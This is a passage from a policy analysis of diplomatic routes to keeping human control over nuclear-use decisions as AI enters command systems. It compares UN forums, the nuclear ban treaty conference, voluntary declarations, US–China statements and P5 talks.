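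Changing the mandate would require consensus, and the parties already struggle to agree on their existing subject. The CCW Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Brazil, Mexico and five other countries had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

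The CCW process is also the best available test of the method in 80/23, in which the Assembly votes for a principle and asks another body to work it out. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 80/57, 2025) called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations. The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed the 2026 resolution. The committee has passed such a resolution every year since 2023. These large majorities may have helped to secure the promise to work on an accord, but they could not turn it into negotiations while a few military powers could withhold consensus. Mexico's resolution had a much smaller majority, and it sends its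 work to bodies where states can also withhold consensus.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Support for human control came most easily at the first Review Conference of the TPNW, which ended at the United Nations on 4 December 2026. The 75 countries that have committed themselves to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, and warned of the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

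No nuclear-armed state could join the TPNW and keep its arsenal, because the treaty completely bans having or using nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states also have reasons to avoid any text written by TPNW parties, even a sensible and detailed standard for human control. During the 2025 committee debate, France called the TPNW incompatible with the NPT, Pakistan complained that the treaty's drafters had ignored the security concerns of states that rely on nuclear weapons, and India and Israel said they were not bound by it.

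The call does help answer the worry that demanding human control makes nuclear use sound acceptable, because the states most committed to abolition have now made that demand themselves. Zimbabwe had already combined the two positions when it voted for 80/23. It said that its vote did not permit any use of nuclear weapons, and that the weapons must stay under human control until states eliminate them. Supporters of abolition can therefore back human control in other forums without giving up their position.

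Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference influenced the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. She pointed out that the United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had just expanded its law on compensating test victims. Parke said both governments knew that this was a key issue for the conference. The timing fits her argument, though both steps may have had domestic causes. A government can also compensate victims without revealing how its nuclear forces work, so the example is weak evidence of whether outside pressure could change a command system.

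## Can voluntary declarations or direct talks among nuclear powers do more?

No government can veto a voluntary declaration, because one government drafts the text and others choose whether to sign it. Direct talks among nuclear powers exclude most governments. Both routes have produced promises of human control over nuclear weapons, including one that China and the United States made together. It is less clear that either can cover the software that informs a nuclear decision.

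### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits on military AI bring governments together with companies and researchers. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a Call to Action at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. Israel attended but did not sign, and India did not sign either. The endorsing governments called for responsible use of military AI in general and made no promise about nuclear weapons.

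Saltini notes that the non-binding Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of September 2024 used language similar to the broad promise that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made in 2022. About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, including dozens without nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but declined to sign, and India and Russia did not endorse it either. China may have disliked other parts of the Blueprint, but it accepted a narrower promise in a statement with the United States two months later, which suggests that the breadth of the nuclear clause was part of the difficulty.

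At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. France and the United Kingdom signed. China declined again, and this time so did the United States. Four months earlier, Su and colleagues had hoped that ideas on AI and nuclear weapons would develop at these summits. Officials can still exchange ideas there, but the text does not commit the three largest nuclear powers, the United States, China and Russia.

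### The clause that disappeared from the Political Declaration

The United States launched its own text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The February 2023 version included the broad promise on nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023, which more than 50 states later endorsed, omitted it. Saltini therefore attributes the clause only to the "original version".

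The most likely reason for the change is that the United States was seeking signatures from many governments without nuclear weapons. Those governments could not carry out the promise themselves, and some would have hesitated to endorse a sentence about the proper way to decide on nuclear use. If that was the reason, it shows a weakness of voluntary texts, because a sponsor can always gain signatures by removing the hardest commitment. China, India and Russia, whose signatures mattered most, did not endorse the shorter version either.

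The Biden administration wrote the declaration, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in such collective texts. It voted against the UN's general resolution on military AI in 2025 and declined to sign in A Coruña. But it repeated the broad nuclear pledge in the First Committee and in its report to NPT parties. It seems willing to announce human control as American policy, but not to treat it as a standard for other governments to develop or supervise.

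### What the 2024 US–China statement covers

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a document, but each government included this in its own account of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

This is the narrow promise. It covers the approval of a strike and leaves out the warning, intelligence and planning software that informs it.

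The US military already uses AI in that earlier work. In March, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in July. The Lima sentence does not restrict such uses of AI.

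The statement also did not set up talks on what control means or a way to report on it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, adds that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Lima sentence matters mainly because of who said it. China had just refused to sign the Blueprint and would abstain on Mexico's resolution a year later, but it made this narrow promise directly to its main rival.

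### The US–China talks of 2026

The US–China talks on AI in September 2026 started among trade officials, whose economic and trade consultations included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

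The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This may matter more for nuclear command than either of the AI arrangements, because an officer who sees an unexplained track needs to reach someone on the other side who can explain it, whatever software produced the alarm. The AI incident channel could serve a similar purpose if the governments extended it to military systems, but Xinhua's list does not mention nuclear command, and trade ministry officials would know little about it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

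Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

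Bessent's agreement is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers all major military operations, which certainly include a nuclear strike. But it is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and the first version even presupposes that the machine makes the decision. Neither version covers warning or intelligence software.

No written statement from the talks records the agreement. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes a more general remark to Xi alone, that the two countries should communicate better about the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump said only that they had agreed guardrails were good. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained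 how the understanding would work. Both governments published the same promise in 2024, but the evidence for the 2026 agreement is the recollection of one American minister, who is not responsible for the armed forces. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the agreement in writing.

### Three leaders in Shenzhen

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is four paragraphs long, and the last reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. The leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

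The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had argued that progress would need sustained contact among diplomatic, political and military experts, and that clear orders from the leaders to begin that contact would be a significant outcome. The leaders promised a dialogue but set no date or agenda. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, expected coordination to continue at working level, but Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. In the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Kimball said the meeting could at best start a process.

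Human control might be one of the easier subjects for such a process. China rejects three-way talks on reducing arsenals because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, interviewed for *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), thought that China had successfully avoided committing itself to such a negotiation. A promise about who decides on nuclear use would not limit any country's warheads, so this objection would not apply. However, China's dislike of transparency would become an obstacle as soon as the other countries asked how it kept the promise.

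### The P5 process and a joint statement

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States already have a forum, the P5 process. Kimball (2026), in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, describes it as an informal discussion among senior nuclear policy officials that began in 2010 and is meant to help each government better understand the others' doctrines and forces. Deputy ministers attend some meetings and technical experts attend others, but heads of state never attend. The meetings are infrequent, and many experts consider them inadequate for the current level of danger.

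Officials of the five met unannounced in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, and none of the governments has described what they discussed. France, which chairs the process, had set out its priorities in April: measures to reduce strategic risks, an end to producing fissile material for weapons, the test-ban treaty and talks on strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks or strategic stability, but France did not list it.

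The most obvious step for the five is a joint statement on human control, and their positions overlap enough for a short one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made the broad promise, China has made the narrow one, and Russia has unilaterally declared "decisive human involvement". All five could probably sign a sentence saying that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons. This would turn Russia's description of its own practice into a promise to the others and extend China's promise to three more states.

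The joint sentence could also do harm. The three Western powers have already made a broader pledge, and a future government in any of them might treat the joint sentence as replacing it. They could prevent that by restating the broader pledge when they sign. Getting Russia to negotiate is harder, because it told NPT parties in 2026 that it would not pursue risk reduction among the five. But it sent officials to New York in October, so it has not abandoned the format entirely.

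If governments sign a short statement before comparing what they mean by its wording, each can go on applying its own meaning. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Saltini commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British debates and then brought together experts from those four countries and the United States. The US State Department funded the study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. In two exercises, the experts worked through how a crisis might escalate if one side believed that its adversary had put AI into its NC3. All five countries wanted AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions, and all stressed keeping humans in the loop, but Saltini could not establish how far they meant the same thing by that phrase.

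Saltini proposes separating uses of AI by risk. The five would agree on a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3, using a scoring system to decide which models qualify. For models below that threshold, officials would hold bilateral talks on retaining human control, while experts meeting unofficially would deal with technical questions such as how to make oversight work in practice. This would cover warning and decision-support software, which the Lima sentence does not. But a moratorium needs a shared test of what counts as high risk, and each government would have to apply it to classified systems that the others cannot see. Saltini was also writing about the language models of 2023, and the scoring would need constant revision as models change.

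The Arms Control Association's 2026 proposals start with the principle of human control and then add safeguards. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls for the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to keeping "effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons", ideally in a binding agreement but otherwise through coordinated action. Coordinated action might suit Russia better than a negotiated text, since each government could issue its own declaration on the same day.

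Kimball also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop software from passing on an order by itself, but it would do less about a false report that a person believes and acts on. Kimball's remaining proposals, that states give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack, would help more with false reports. A leader with hours to respond can check a machine's warning, and other governments would not need to know how the machine works. These proposals are also much larger concessions than a statement about human control, because they would change how nuclear powers plan to fight.

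### Arguments for and against small groups

Small groups can keep secrets more easily, and their members can send the people who run the systems and can carry out what they promise. Perry World House adds that because much AI comes from private companies, the standards and methods for testing it are partly public, and an agreement could refer to those instead of to classified programmes. It also considers the speed of AI development a weaker objection than people suppose, because armed forces take years to adopt a new technology.

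A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would be hard to verify, even among a small group of states. Governments are still arguing over a US accusation that China carried out a ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, even though explosions shake the ground and stations around the world monitor for them. A change to the software in a command centre produces no such signal. States would therefore have to trust each other to keep the promise, in a small group as much as in the General Assembly. Private talks might build some of that trust, but they also make it easier for governments to say nothing when a promise is broken.

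Talks among a few states also suffer when relations worsen. In January 2022 the five jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In October 2026, in the same week as the P5 meeting, an American official repeated the testing charge against China at a public event that diplomats called "confrontational". Kimball thinks this hurt the prospects for talks among the five on monitoring nuclear tests. Formal treaties are vulnerable too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. A binding text on human control would be harder to abandon than a line in a summit communiqué, but it would still depend on governments wanting to renew it.

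None of these formats includes India or Pakistan, whose leaders may have the least time to judge a warning. States without nuclear weapons have no say either, although a mistake could kill their citizens. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said of the Shenzhen declaration's attack on international courts that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Many NPT parties would say the same of a nuclear agreement reached without them. The nuclear powers could partly address this complaint by publishing any agreement and taking questions on it at NPT meetings, but they have not yet published an agenda for October.

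Most analysts who favour small groups want to start with them. Su and colleagues put talks among the five in the middle of a sequence that could end in a UN body. Saltini proposed the five-power moratorium in 2023, and in 2025 urged the European Union to raise the subject at both REAIM and the NPT. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit first, with help from AI developers, researchers and the wider international community.

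Perry World House comes closer to proposing a substitute. It doubts that Cold War arms-control treaties can serve three great nuclear powers, and is looking for new measures on AI that Beijing and successive American presidents might accept. But it does not argue against discussion at the UN. Russia, by contrast, wants talks mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. If those talks became the only venue, the governments that had asked the most detailed questions about human control would be excluded.
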